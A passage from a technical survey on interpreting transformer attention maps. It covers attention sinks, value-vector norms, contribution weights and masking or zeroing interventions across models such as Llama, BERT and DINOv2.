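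The rescaled weights are those the head would have if one masked its connection to the sink, so they describe an altered model, not the one that produced the text. They also don't predict what happens when the sink disappears for another reason. Li removed it from Llama 3 8B by holding three coordinates of the residual stream at ordinary values. The average weight on BOS fell from 0.675 to 0.049. Rescaling would have raised each token's weight on itself from 0.047 to about 0.14, but removing the sink left it almost unchanged at 0.044. The freed weight spread thinly over many tokens. This result is a reason for caution about rescaling, but it doesn't show how a healthy model without sinks would behave, because Li tested only eight texts and the change also damaged the model's predictions.

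Leaving out the sink does no harm if the question is only which word ranks highest. Clark and colleagues ignored [SEP] and [CLS] when they measured how often each of BERT's heads gave the most weight to the grammatically related word, and they report that this made little difference to the accuracy of most heads. But this ranking doesn't show whether the top word had a weight of 0.6 or 0.03.

Two papers from 2026 handle the sink very differently. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and use attention weights to decide how much each token of an answer counts. They ask the model which answer is better and take the attention weights from its one-letter verdict to the tokens of each answer. They average these weights over the heads of the last layer, then rescale them to add up to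 one within each answer.

In one of Huang and colleagues' two models, the first token of an answer had 12.55 per cent of the weight and the second had only 3.35 per cent. In the other model, the first token had 8.25 per cent. Huang and colleagues judged that opening tokens seldom matter, so they reset the first token's weight to the average, which is one divided by the number of tokens, and rescaled the rest. In an answer of 269 tokens, this lowers the first token's weight from 12.55 per cent to 0.37 per cent and raises every other weight by about 14 per cent, far less than the twentyfold increase in the example above.

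The earlier rescaling within each answer may distort more. The rescaled weights add up to one whether the answer received 90 per cent of the verdict's attention or 2 per cent, with the remainder going to the rest of the prompt. The method also starts from a single row of weights, which can't show whether other tokens also give high weight to the answer's first token. That token is in the middle of a longer prompt, so it is not the usual first-token sink. Huang and colleagues report better results than with several other training methods. This makes the weights useful for training, but does not establish that the verdict depended on the tokens with the largest weights.

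Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured attention in all 1,024 heads of Mistral 7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from novels, and found that 59.8 per cent of the weight fell on sinks. Oskin excludes the sink weight when working out what the heads attend to, but reports it separately, so readers can convert shares of the non-sink weight into shares of the total. For example, content words at least 65 tokens back receive 18.4 per cent of the non-sink weight, which is about 7 per cent of the total.

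Oskin also measures how often each head places at least 90 per cent of its weight on sinks, and calls this the head's rate of abstention. The median is 3.8 per cent, and a quarter of the heads exceed 22.6 per cent. So although sinks hold most of the weight overall, few heads reach that threshold most of the time. In two of the layers, Oskin spread a head's sink weight evenly over the 64 most recent tokens. This harmed the model more than switching the head off, which is a good reason not to credit that weight to other tokens.

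Counting the sink separately is better for reading a map because it preserves the difference between a weight of 0.03 and one of 0.57. The count depends on which tokens qualify as sinks. Oskin includes BOS, the first 64 positions of each passage, all newlines and any token that receives more than 5 per cent of the passage's total weight. A head that retrieves a name from the opening sentence would therefore count as abstaining.

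### Where the check fails

A sink's position can change with the text. Su and colleagues list strong delimiters and words with little meaning, along with the first tokens, among the usual sinks in large language models. In BERT's last layers, full stops and commas receive much of the weight. Oskin found that at layer 2 of Mistral 7B, the residual stream at the first newline had 712 times the typical norm, even more than at BOS. Later newlines had ordinary norms. If the first newline comes after token 20 in one text and token 50 in another, a sink on it will change position, and the weight will seem to follow the content. Looking down the newline's column in the attention matrix can reveal the sink, because many unrelated tokens will still attend to it. One can also add an earlier newline and see whether the weight moves to it.

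Li found a related problem in Pythia-160m, where three heads in the last layer put nearly all their weight on a few recurring positions other than BOS. Li's measure did not count these heads as sink heads because it tracked only BOS.

An attention weight that stays the same when the content changes may be part of a broadcast rather than a no-op. Su and colleagues define a sink as a token that gets a large weight but contributes little, and Guo and colleagues call a head dormant when it adds little to the residual stream. Both definitions depend on contribution, which an attention map doesn't show, so the map can only suggest that a token is a sink or that a head is dormant.

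It is also a mistake to assume that a token influenced the output because its weight follows the content. The apostrophe head in Gemma would produce the same attention map if the apostrophe's value vector were close to zero, and Barbero and colleagues had to measure the value vectors to rule that out. One BERT head finds the right verb 86.8 per cent of the time, so its weights track grammar, but BERT might make the same predictions without that head.

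## Second check: what the attended token adds to the head's output

The second check is to multiply each attended token's attention weight by its projected value vector, which gives what the token adds to the head's output. This requires access to the model.

The terms are vectors with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so researchers reduce each one to a single number. The older method uses only the term's length. A newer method also uses its direction, because terms that point in opposite directions cancel.

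### Weight times the length of the value vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed multiplying each attention weight by the norm of the projected value vector. With uⱼ for the projected vector vⱼ W_O, the measure is

‖aᵢⱼ uⱼ‖ = aᵢⱼ ‖uⱼ‖

If all value vectors in a head had the same norm, ranking tokens by the norm of their weighted value vectors would give the same order as ranking them by weight. Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether the norms are equal in BERT, using 992 Wikipedia passages. In an average head, the norms typically lay between 0.78 and 1.22 times their mean. In the head with the widest relative spread, the norms ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

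A spread of 22 per cent seldom turns a dominant weight into a minor contribution. But in BERT the norms are correlated with the weights for some tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between weight and norm, which is −1 if the largest weights always go with the shortest vectors. It was −0.69 for the separator [SEP], −0.34 for the opening marker [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. Multiplying by the norm therefore shrank the large weights on the markers and punctuation considerably, and these tokens turned out to add little. This result supports an earlier suggestion by Clark and colleagues, who hadn't measured any value vectors, that attention to [SEP] is a no-op.

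Common words have short value vectors in BERT too. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the norm of its value vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. Without markers and punctuation, the figures were 0.69 and 0.28. A common word can therefore receive as much attention weight as a rare one and still add less to the output.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure against a reference word alignment. They trained a German-to-English translation model and matched each English word to the German word with either the largest weight or the largest weighted norm. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent with weights and 25.0 per cent with norms, compared with 28.4 per cent for fast_align, a dedicated alignment program. Much of the improvement came from tokens such as the end-of-sentence marker, which had large weights but short vectors. But the choice of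 layer mattered far more than the choice of measure, since the error rates averaged over all layers were 68.5 per cent with weights and 60.4 per cent with norms.

Recent models show the same pattern, with one exception. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines vision-language models, which process images and text together. In models whose layers can all attend to the full input, image sinks received 29 to 77 per cent of the attention within the image, but the norm of what they added was only 3 to 16 per cent of the output's norm. This was because their value vectors were less than a tenth as long as the median for the image.

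The exception is Gemma-4, which has some sliding-window layers, where a token can attend only to nearby positions. These layers cannot reach the sink in the text, and the image sinks in these layers have value vectors of ordinary length. We can measure the sinks' effect by the cosine between the head's output with and without their terms, which is 1 if the direction is unchanged and 0 if it turns by a right angle. The cosine was at least 0.98 in the full-attention models but between 0.02 and 0.67 in Gemma-4's sliding-window layers, so the sinks largely determined the heads' output in those layers.

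*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the attention that sinks receive to predict whether a model's answer is made up. The scores that help with this prediction seem to come mainly from sinks with longer value vectors.

Small weights can also be misleading. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, found many value vectors in GPT-2 that received very little attention but were long enough to dominate the sum. For example, a weight of 0.1 on a vector of norm 20 produces a term of norm 2, while a weight of 0.9 on a vector of norm 1 produces a term of norm 0.9. They also trained a GPT-2 model that scales all its value vectors to the same norm, which removed this problem without changing the model's performance.

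Multiplying by the norm can establish that a head writes very little. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that, by the triangle inequality, a head's output is never longer than the sum of its terms' lengths. If the lengths in a row add up to very little, the output must be short too. A large sum doesn't guarantee a long output, because long terms can cancel.

### Adding direction: contribution weights

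Cunningham and Muça Cirone, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measure how far each term points in the direction of the output it helps to form. If oᵢ is the head's projected output for token i, the contribution weight of token j is

cᵢⱼ = (oᵢ · aᵢⱼ uⱼ) / ‖oᵢ‖²

The dot product in the numerator keeps the part of the term that lies along the output and ignores the part at right angles to it. The formula can also be written as a product of three factors:

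cᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ × (‖uⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(uⱼ, oᵢ)

The first factor is the attention weight. The second is the relative norm, the length of the token's projected value vector divided by the length of the output. The third is the alignment, which runs from 1 when the vector points the same way as the output to −1 when it points the opposite way.

Contribution weights in a row add up to one, like attention weights, because the terms add up to oᵢ and the dot product of oᵢ with itself is ‖oᵢ‖². Unlike attention weights, they can be negative or greater than one. A negative value means that the token's term has a component opposite to the head's output.

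Setting token j's value vector to zero while keeping the attention weights fixed multiplies the output's length along its original direction by 1 − cᵢⱼ. If the contribution weight cᵢⱼ is 0.9, a tenth of that length remains, and if it is −1, the length doubles. Masking the connection would give a different result because the other attention weights would grow.

Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their value vectors lie on one axis, at −0.25 and 2. The terms are −0.2 and 0.4, so the output is 0.2. The first token has 80 per cent of the attention weight but only 33 per cent of the total length of the terms (0.2 out of 0.6). Its contribution weight is 0.8 × 1.25 × (−1), or −100 per cent, and the second token's is 200 per cent. The first token therefore halves the output, from 0.4 to 0.2, despite having the larger attention weight.

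The first token has a short value vector, so the output shrinks at first as that token takes more of the weight. With a weight of a on the first token, the output is 2 − 2.25a, which reaches zero at a = 0.889 and then grows in the opposite direction.

| Weight on the first token | Head output | First token's share of the terms' total length | First token's contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.875 | 11% | −14% |
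| 0.80 | 0.200 | 33% | −100% |
| 0.88 | 0.020 | 48% | −1,100% |
| 0.90 | −0.025 | 53% | 900% |
| 1.00 | −0.250 | 100% | 100% |

When the first token's attention weight rises from 0.88 to 0.90, the head barely changes, but the token's contribution weight jumps from −1,100 to 900 per cent. This happens because the denominator of the contribution weight is the output, which passes through zero in between, leaving the contribution weight undefined at that point. Very large positive or negative values therefore indicate that the terms nearly cancel. In such a row, it is best to ignore the percentages and use the lengths of the terms and of the output.

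A token can also change the head's output while having a contribution weight near zero, if the term it adds is nearly at right angles to the output. Suppose one token adds the vector (0, 1) and another adds (1, −1), so that the output is (1, 0). The first token's contribution weight is zero, because its term has no part along the output. Without that term, however, the output would be (1, −1), which is 41 per cent longer and points 45 degrees away. The cosine between the outputs with and without the term, as used for the vision-language models, catches this case.

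### Measuring against the head or against the layer

A head's contribution weights add up to one even when its output is tiny. If the sink supplies all of that output, its contribution weight is 100 per cent, which looks like strong evidence of influence. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore define a second version that replaces the head's own output with the combined output of all heads in the layer. These weights add up to one across all tokens and heads combined.

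For example, suppose a resting head writes a vector of norm 0.02, almost all of it from BOS, and the layer's combined output has a norm of 2 and the same direction. BOS then contributes nearly 100 per cent of the head's output but only about 1 per cent of the layer's. Measuring against the head's output shows which token that output came from, while measuring against the layer's also takes into account how much the head wrote. Readers comparing figures from different papers need to know which measure each paper uses.

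In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token contributes far less to the layer's output than its attention weight suggests. On FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that it received 70.8 per cent of the attention weight on average but supplied 14.2 per cent of the output. Positive and negative contributions cancel in this average, so the token's contribution may be much larger in individual rows of the attention map. The paper also prints exactly the same figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

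The sink also makes heads look more selective than they are. Cunningham and Muça Cirone used entropy, which rises as weight spreads over more tokens, to measure how concentrated the weights are. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attention weights had an average entropy of 1.21, equivalent to an even spread over about three tokens. With the first token excluded, the average was 2.61 for attention weights, or about 14 tokens, and 2.27 for contribution weights, or about 10 tokens. Among the ordinary tokens, contributions to the head's output are therefore somewhat more concentrated than attention, because some attended tokens have value vectors that point away from the output.

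### What happens when researchers remove tokens

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested their measure by removing tokens in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. They ranked the tokens in each layer by four scores: the attention weight, the weight times the value norm, that product divided by the norm of the layer's output, and the absolute value of the contribution weight. To remove a token, they set its projected value vector to zero and let the change carry into later layers.

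Removing the tokens that a good score ranks highest should make the model predict much worse, and removing those it ranks lowest should make little difference. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to the actual text. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, contribution weights did best and raw attention weights did worst in all four models and at every removal rate. Accounting for direction improved the results more than either adjustment for length. On multiple-choice and reading tests, Llama 3.1 8B also kept its accuracy longest when tokens were dropped by contribution weight.

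The main experiment left out the sinks, though. Cunningham and Muça Cirone protected from removal every token whose vector had a cosine above 0.95 with that of BOS, reasoning that removing sinks damages a model so badly that it would confound the comparison. The experiment therefore shows that contribution weights are better at ranking ordinary tokens, but it doesn't directly show what a large weight on the first token means.

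An appendix repeats the test with the sinks included. When tokens were removed in order of attention weight, the sinks went first and the models' performance collapsed immediately. When they were removed in order of contribution weight, performance declined more gradually. By the standard of the main experiment, where a score does well if removing its top tokens does great damage, the attention weights had correctly identified the tokens the models most needed. Cunningham and Muça Cirone instead read the result as a failure of attention weights, which in their view wrongly rank sinks as the most important tokens.

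The other half of the appendix gives similar evidence from Qwen3 8B, which has several sinks. Most of the scores ranked some of these sinks among the least important tokens, yet removing them harmed the model early on. A token that contributes little to each head's output can therefore have a large effect on the model, particularly when the experimenter removes its contribution from every layer at once.

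### How much the weight alone predicts

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also tested how well each factor predicts the contribution weight measured against the layer's output. They fitted regressions to 5 million data points from Llama 3.1 8B and report R², the share of the variation that a predictor accounts for.

| Predictor | First token | Later tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 | 0.055 |
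| Weight × relative norm | 0.157 | 0.579 | 0.489 |
| Weight × alignment | 0.611 | 0.834 | 0.305 |
| Relative norm × alignment | 0.725 | 0.021 | 0.020 |

The attention weight accounts for 8 per cent of the variation in what the first token contributes and 45 per cent for later tokens. A reader can therefore tell almost nothing about how much the first token adds in a given row from how dark the first column is there. For later tokens, a darker cell tends to mean a larger contribution, but more than half of the variation remains unexplained. The results on GSM8K were nearly the same, at 8.5 per cent for the first token and 45.5 per cent for later tokens.

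Among later tokens, correcting for alignment helps far more than correcting for length. When first and later tokens are pooled, length helps more, probably because it separates sinks, which have short value vectors, from other tokens. This is a reason to start with the weighted norm when checking whether a dark cell is a sink, and to add alignment when comparing ordinary words.

These numbers are easy to over-interpret because the regression predicts the researchers' own measure. The contribution weight is defined as the product of all three factors, so that product would have an R² of exactly 1 in any model. A low R² for the attention weight means that the other two factors vary a good deal. It isn't independent evidence that contribution weights capture influence; the removal tests are the relevant evidence for that. Some of the gap may also arise because attention weights add up to one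 in every head, while contribution weights measured against the layer are smaller in heads with smaller outputs.

### Whether sinks suppress other tokens

In the two-token example, the first token's value vector pointed against the second token's. Cunningham and Muça Cirone report that this is typical of sinks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's value vector had a cosine of about −0.2 with those of later tokens, while the later tokens' value vectors had a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. They conclude that sinks actively suppress information. This contradicts the more common view, found in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, that the weight on the first token adds nothing meaningful.

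Their explanation is that a head still gives a little weight to each of many tokens when none of them is a strong match. Because the value vectors of those tokens partly agree in direction, their small terms add up to a drift in their average direction. The sink's term points partly the other way and cancels some of this drift. In a summary for non-specialists, Cunningham and Muça Cirone compare the first token to a brake.

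They describe the effect with a formula for the length of a head's output. Let a be the weight on the sink and u₁ its projected value vector. Let k be the norm of the average of the other value vectors, weighted by the attention they receive, and let g be the dot product of that average with u₁. Then

‖o‖ ≈ √(a²‖u₁‖² + 2a(1 − a)g + (1 − a)²k²)

For a single row this follows from expanding the square. The approximation lies in treating k and g as constant across a head's rows, which fitted the data fairly well in most layers. The output is shortest at

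a = (k² − g) / (k² − 2g + ‖u₁‖²)

In the two-token example, k is 2, g is −0.5 and the sink's norm is 0.25, which gives 4.5 / 5.0625, or 0.889, as before. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found the same U-shaped curve in a head of Llama 3.1 8B, where the outputs were shortest at sink weights clearly below 1. A head that puts 0.98 of its weight on the sink may therefore have a slightly longer output than one that puts 0.90 there.

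The cancellation is usually much weaker than in the example, where both vectors lie on one axis. If the norms are still 0.25 and 2 but the vectors have a cosine of −0.2, the output is shortest at a sink weight of 0.96. Its norm is then 0.237, only 5 per cent below the 0.25 it would have if the sink received all the weight. If the remaining weight is spread evenly over many tokens that have a cosine of 0.2 with one another, their average opposes the sink more directly. The output is then shortest at a sink weight of 0.85, with a norm of 0.19, which is 22 per cent below 0.25. Most of the reduction in these heads still occurs because the sink's value vector is short.

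A minimum below 1 also does not show that a sink opposes other tokens. If the sink is at right angles to the rest (g = 0), the formula gives a minimum of k² / (k² + ‖u₁‖²), which is still below 1. The negative cosines are better evidence, and the vision-language models provide some independent support for them. In those models, the median cosine between the value vectors of image tokens and that of the sink in the text was −0.1.

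Cunningham and Muça Cirone then tested whether the sink's value vector affects the model's predictions. In layers 2 to 30 of the Llama model, they multiplied the first token's value vector by a factor between 0 and 1, changing nothing else. Across 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, perplexity rose steadily as they reduced the factor. A shorter vector should have made little difference if the sink were only a place to leave surplus weight.

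This is good evidence that the first token's value vector is not negligible, but weaker evidence for suppression, because shrinking the vector removes all its effects at once. Later layers may, for instance, depend on the nearly constant vector that a sink adds to many tokens, which *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes as a shared bias. A test that kept the vector's length but turned it at right angles to the other tokens would distinguish the two explanations.

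Cunningham and Muça Cirone also offer as evidence a plot of one head's outputs, which illustrates cancellation but does not test whether the model benefits from it. They marked a cone that contains 90 per cent of the ordinary value vectors. With the sink in place, the shortest outputs lay outside the cone. Once they set the sink's value vector to zero, these outputs fell inside it. This was to be expected, because without the sink's term an output is a sum of ordinary value vectors with positive weights, so it has to point in roughly the same direction as they do.

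### Finding heads that write almost nothing

Sometimes it is enough to know whether a head writes anything, whichever token it comes from. A common shortcut is to check the first token's weight, assuming that a head attending mostly to that token has an output close to zero. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this shortcut against alternatives in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. They point out that a head can also write almost nothing by attending to several tokens with short value vectors, in which case the first token's weight need not be large.

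The paper compares six scores. Two use only the attention weights: the average weight on the first token and the average entropy of the rows. Two use only value vectors: the norm of the first token's vector and the average norm over all tokens. The last two use the norm of the head's output, either at the final token or averaged over all tokens. Dividing each score by the average for the heads in the same layer brings the total to 12.

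The scores select different heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each score's threshold to select about 10 per cent of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Less than a fifth of the heads selected by any other score were also selected by first-token weight, except for the layer-adjusted version of first-token weight. Random selection would have produced an overlap of about a tenth.

To find out which selections were right, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues switched off heads in 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. The models answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions on 57 subjects, with five worked examples before each question. For every question, the researchers recomputed the scores and set the outputs of the selected heads to zero, so the heads switched off could differ between questions. They then looked for the largest share of heads they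 could switch off while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the original.

That share averaged 4.61 per cent with first-token weight as the score and 12.18 per cent with the best of the other 11 scores for each model. First-token weight alone would therefore have missed inactive heads amounting to more than 7 per cent of all heads.

The comparison somewhat favours the alternatives, because it sets first-token weight against the best of 11, chosen after seeing the results. In three models, first-token weight did better than all the others, by at most 1.17 percentage points. But the average output norm, adjusted for the layer, did well in almost every model, ranking first in eight and in the top three in 13. On two further tests, PIQA and WinoGrande, the average shares were 21.38 and 14.45 per cent with the best alternative, against 10.01 and 6.90 with first-token weight.

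The gap was widest in the OLMo 2 models. In one of them, first-token weight identified 2.14 per cent of the heads as inactive, while the best alternative identified 20.60 per cent. These models split their surplus weight between the first token and a second sink further along, so the average weight on the first token understates how much goes to sinks. Qwen2.5 7B tends to use the second token as its sink. A reader who looks only at the first column of the map would miss both this sink and the second one in OLMo 2.

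It is also hard to set a fixed threshold for first-token weight. To select 15 per cent of the heads in one OLMo 2 model, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA. Both are below the 0.3 that many studies require for a sink. For the adjusted output norm, the thresholds were 0.457 and 0.435, so the selected heads had output norms below about 45 per cent of their layer's average. Text length may explain part of the difference between the first-token thresholds, because the MMLU prompts are about 3,000 tokens long.

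Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured each head's output before multiplying it by the output matrix, which can lengthen or shorten it. In three models they repeated the test with the projected output. On average, they could switch off 8.29 per cent of heads when they chose them by projected output, 8.60 per cent by output before projection, and 2.64 per cent by first-token weight. Projection therefore made little difference overall, but it may matter more in a single head, and the projected output is what reaches the residual stream.

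In this study, a head counts as inactive if removing it keeps the model's average score on a particular test within 1 per cent of the original. Individual answers may still have changed in both directions. The selection also relies on averages over all tokens. If a head's output has a norm of 0.05 in 60 rows of a text and 2 in the four rows where it retrieves something, its average is 0.17, which would count as inactive in a layer where other heads average 1. A reader interested in a particular row should compute the head's output norm for that row and compare it with those of other heads at the same token.

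The weight on the first token may still be informative in some parts of a model. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed single heads from Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B and measured the effect on MMLU. In the deeper layers, removing heads with higher weights on BOS tended to reduce accuracy less. This is compatible with the findings of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, who switched off many heads at once and looked for a score that works throughout the model. Depth could also explain part of the correlation, if deeper layers have both stronger sinks and more heads that the model can spare.

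## Third check: what changes when the connection is altered

The second check measures what a token supplies while the model runs as usual, but it can't show what the head would have done without that token. To find out, researchers alter one part of the head during a run and compare the result with an unaltered run. They can do this in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same large attention weight.

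### Four interventions and their questions

For one row of an attention map, let a be the weight on the token under test, v that token's value vector and o the head's output. Let m be the average of the other tokens' value vectors, weighted by the attention they receive. Then

o = a v + (1 − a) m

Each intervention changes the output in its own way.

| Intervention | Change in the head's output | Question it answers |
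|---|---|---|
| Set the value vector to zero, keep the weights | −a v | Does it matter what the token supplied? |
| Replace the value vector with another vector w, keep the weights | a (w − v) | Does it matter that the token supplied this vector and not another? |
| Mask the connection | a (m − v) | What happens if the head has to use the other tokens instead? |
| Set the whole head's output to zero | −o | Does it matter what the head wrote, whichever token it came from? |

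*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) combines three of these in a single formula: a penalty on the sink's score, a substitute for its value vector and a switch for the whole head. The experiments use one at a time so that any effect has a single cause. Zeroing the value vector leaves the weights unchanged, so it tests whether the sink supplies useful information. Switching off the whole head also removes what the head took from tokens with small weights, so it can't show that the sink caused an effect.

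### What masking does to the output

Masking leaves the head with the output (o − a v) / (1 − a), which equals m. Subtracting the original output gives the change:

m − o = a / (1 − a) × (o − v)

Because o − v equals (1 − a)(m − v), the change also equals a(m − v), as in the table. Masking a token therefore has the same effect on the head's output as keeping its weight and replacing its value vector with the average of the others.

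Suppose a resting head places a weight of 0.95 on a sink whose value vector is zero, and its output has norm 0.1. The factor a / (1 − a) is 19, so masking the sink changes the output by a vector of norm 1.9 and raises its norm from 0.1 to 2. Setting the value vector to zero changes nothing because it is already zero. Removing the whole head subtracts a vector of norm 0.1. Masking this one connection therefore changes the residual stream 19 times as much as removing the whole head, even though the sink token added nothing to the head's output.

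Masking may change a retrieving head's output about as much as it changes the resting head's. Suppose the retrieving head puts 0.95 of its weight on a token with a value vector of norm 2, and the other tokens' value vectors average to a vector of norm 1 at right angles to it. Masking the token then changes the output by a vector of norm 2.1. A large effect from masking shows that the head's output depends on the connection, but not whether the token supplied information.

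Masking changes little if m is close to v. This can happen in a resting head with two sinks, when both have short value vectors and the second already holds most of the weight that isn't on the first. Masking the first sink then shifts most of its weight to the second, and the head's output stays close to zero.

A weaker version of masking lowers the token's score without blocking the connection completely. The study of text-to-image models typically subtracts 10 from the sink's score. That reduces a weight of 0.95 to less than 0.001, but a weight of 0.9999 only to about 0.31, so the strongest sinks keep part of their weight. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* multiplies the sink's weight by a factor between 0 and 1 and then rescales the row. With a factor of 0.5, a weight of 0.95 falls only to 0.90, because rescaling restores most of what the factor removed.

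Altering a connection may also affect the head's output and the model's final output differently. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compares masking BOS with zeroing its value vector in a model that controls a robot. The model starts from random noise and refines it into a movement over several steps. Masking caused the larger change within the attention layer on average, but it changed the final movement less than zeroing did for all 15 starting states tested.

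The other tokens, with their larger weights, might explain this by making up for what BOS had supplied, but only if m were close to v. The measurements show that on average it isn't, though they leave out about half of the rows in layer 1, where BOS receives the most attention. Another possible explanation is that the later layers or refinement steps absorb one kind of change better than the other. Whatever the reason, a researcher can't assume that the intervention with the larger effect on one layer also has the larger effect on the output.

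### Why small score changes have little effect

Gradients offer a cheaper test than masking, because they estimate the effect of a tiny change without making it. If the token's score rises by a small amount ε, its exponential grows by a factor of about 1 + ε, and every weight in the row then shrinks slightly so that the sum stays at one. The output gains ε a v from the token and loses ε a o through the rescaling. Its sensitivity to the score is therefore

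a (v − o) = a (1 − a)(v − m)

In the resting head, the sink's value vector v is zero and the output o has a norm of 0.1, so the sensitivity has a norm of 0.095. Because the output is close to the sink's value vector, a small change in the sink's weight hardly changes the output. With the same value vectors and a weight of 0.5, the sensitivity would have a norm of 0.5.

The sensitivity can't stand in for masking, because masking changes this output by 20 times as much as the sensitivity. If the sensitivity stayed constant, lowering the sink's score by 5 would raise the norm from 0.1 to about 0.58. But the norm rises to 1.77, because the sensitivity grows as attention moves away from the sink.

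A small sensitivity doesn't show that the head is inactive either. If the attended token has a value vector of norm 2 and the others average to zero, a weight of 0.95 again gives a sensitivity of 0.095, although the head writes a vector of norm 1.9. The sensitivity is small because it includes the factor 1 − a, which is small for any weight close to one. The gradients that Clark and colleagues measured in BERT avoid this problem because they are taken with respect to the attention weight itself. The change in output per unit of weight is then v, which is small only if the value vector is short.

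### A no-op and a broadcast in small models

Fesser and colleagues trained small transformers on two tasks. One requires a head to write nothing for some tokens, and the other requires it to send the same vector to all tokens. Because they knew what each model had to compute, they could check whether the interventions distinguished the two behaviors.

In the no-op task, a one-head model processes sequences of 32 random vectors. The model must output some tokens unchanged, so the head must add nothing to them. It must output zero for the others, so the head must cancel each token's own vector. The first position holds the same vector in every sequence and doesn't count towards the error, so the model can use it as a sink.

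The trained head gave the sink position 99.3 per cent of the weight in rows where it should write nothing, and 1.2 per cent in the others. The sink's projected value vector had a norm of 0.063, against 7.87 for an ordinary token. Fesser and colleagues then intervened and measured the squared error on the task, along with the typical change per coordinate of the output in the rows where the head should write nothing.

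| Intervention on the sink | Task error | Change in resting rows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0 |
| Set its value vector to zero | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Insert an ordinary token's value vector | 0.500 | 0.979 |
| Mask it | 0.144 | 0.500 |

The formulas above account for these sizes. A vector of norm 7.87 with 64 coordinates has a typical coordinate of 0.984. Multiplying this by the weight of 0.993 gives 0.977, close to the measured 0.979. Masking had about half the effect, as expected if m is about half as long as an ordinary value vector. An average of several unrelated vectors is usually shorter than any one of them.

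The third row of the table also shows that a weight on the first position can be effective. When that position held an ordinary vector, the weight passed it on at almost full strength. Fesser and colleagues also inserted the sink's value vector from another sequence, which changed nothing. That control is uninformative here because the first position holds the same vector in every sequence.

In the broadcast task, a model with two attention layers must add a rotated copy of one token, the source, to every token in the sequence. The source is whichever token lies furthest along a fixed direction, so its position in the sequence varies. In both layers, the trained model put an average of more than 90 per cent of its attention weight on the source. The two attention patterns looked similar, but the interventions affected them differently.

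| Intervention | Task error, layer 1 | Task error, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Set an ordinary token's value vector to zero | 0.055 | 0.049 |
| Set the source's value vector to zero | 4.365 | 3.073 |
| Mask the source | 0.589 | 2.269 |

Zeroing did the most damage in layer 1, which might suggest that layer 1 sends out the copy. To test this, Fesser and colleagues replaced the source's value vector with the source's value vector from a second sequence, the donor. If the value vector carries the copy, the model should add the donor's source to every token.

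In layer 2, inserting the donor's source reduced the squared distance between the actual output and the output that source should produce from 1.914 to 0.230. Inserting an ordinary value vector from the donor changed the output by a similar amount but raised the distance to 2.123. In layer 1, inserting the donor's source reduced the distance only to 1.868. The model depends on the layer 1 connection for something, but that connection doesn't directly supply the vector that every token receives. Zeroing couldn't have shown this, because it removes everything the value vector carries at once.

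The two layers' roles vary between trained models. In another model that Fesser and colleagues describe, layer 1 did the broadcasting, and each token in layer 2 attended mostly to itself.

### Both kinds of sink in DINOv2

Fesser and colleagues used the small models to derive two measurements that require no intervention. The first is the norm of the sink's value vector divided by that of the other tokens' value vectors. A low ratio suggests a no-op. The second is the stable rank of the head's output across all rows, which equals 1 if every token receives a multiple of the same vector and rises as the outputs become more varied. A sink value vector with an ordinary norm, combined with a stable rank near 1, suggests a broadcast.

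They applied both measurements to DINOv2, a family of vision transformers from Meta. In the largest model, the sinks fell into two groups. Most sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual, while most in the deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and outputs with a stable rank near 1. The sink also moved with depth, from the [CLS] marker in early layers to image patches in later ones. In a smaller DINOv2 model, some heads had a sink for nearly 80 per cent of images, while neighbouring heads never had one.

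A stable rank near 1 is almost guaranteed when one token with an ordinary value vector takes nearly all the weight. It shows that the tokens receive the same vector, but not that this vector carries information about the image. It also doesn't show that the tokens become alike, since adding exactly the same vector to every token leaves the differences between them unchanged.

Fesser and colleagues then intervened on the sinks and measured the change in the patches' vectors after the last layer. For sinks with short value vectors, it made little difference whether they set the value vector to zero, replaced it with the head's average sink value or took one from another image. Inserting an ordinary value vector or removing attention to the sink changed the patches' vectors much more. These sinks therefore behaved like the no-op in the small model.

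For sinks with value vectors of ordinary length, zeroing and masking both caused substantial changes. But replacing the sink's value vector with its counterpart from another image had much less effect than replacing it with an ordinary value vector. These sinks therefore seem to supply nearly the same vector whatever the image shows. If they had collected information about the image and passed it on, a vector from the wrong image should have been disruptive. Only the model trained on the artificial task clearly broadcast content from its own input.

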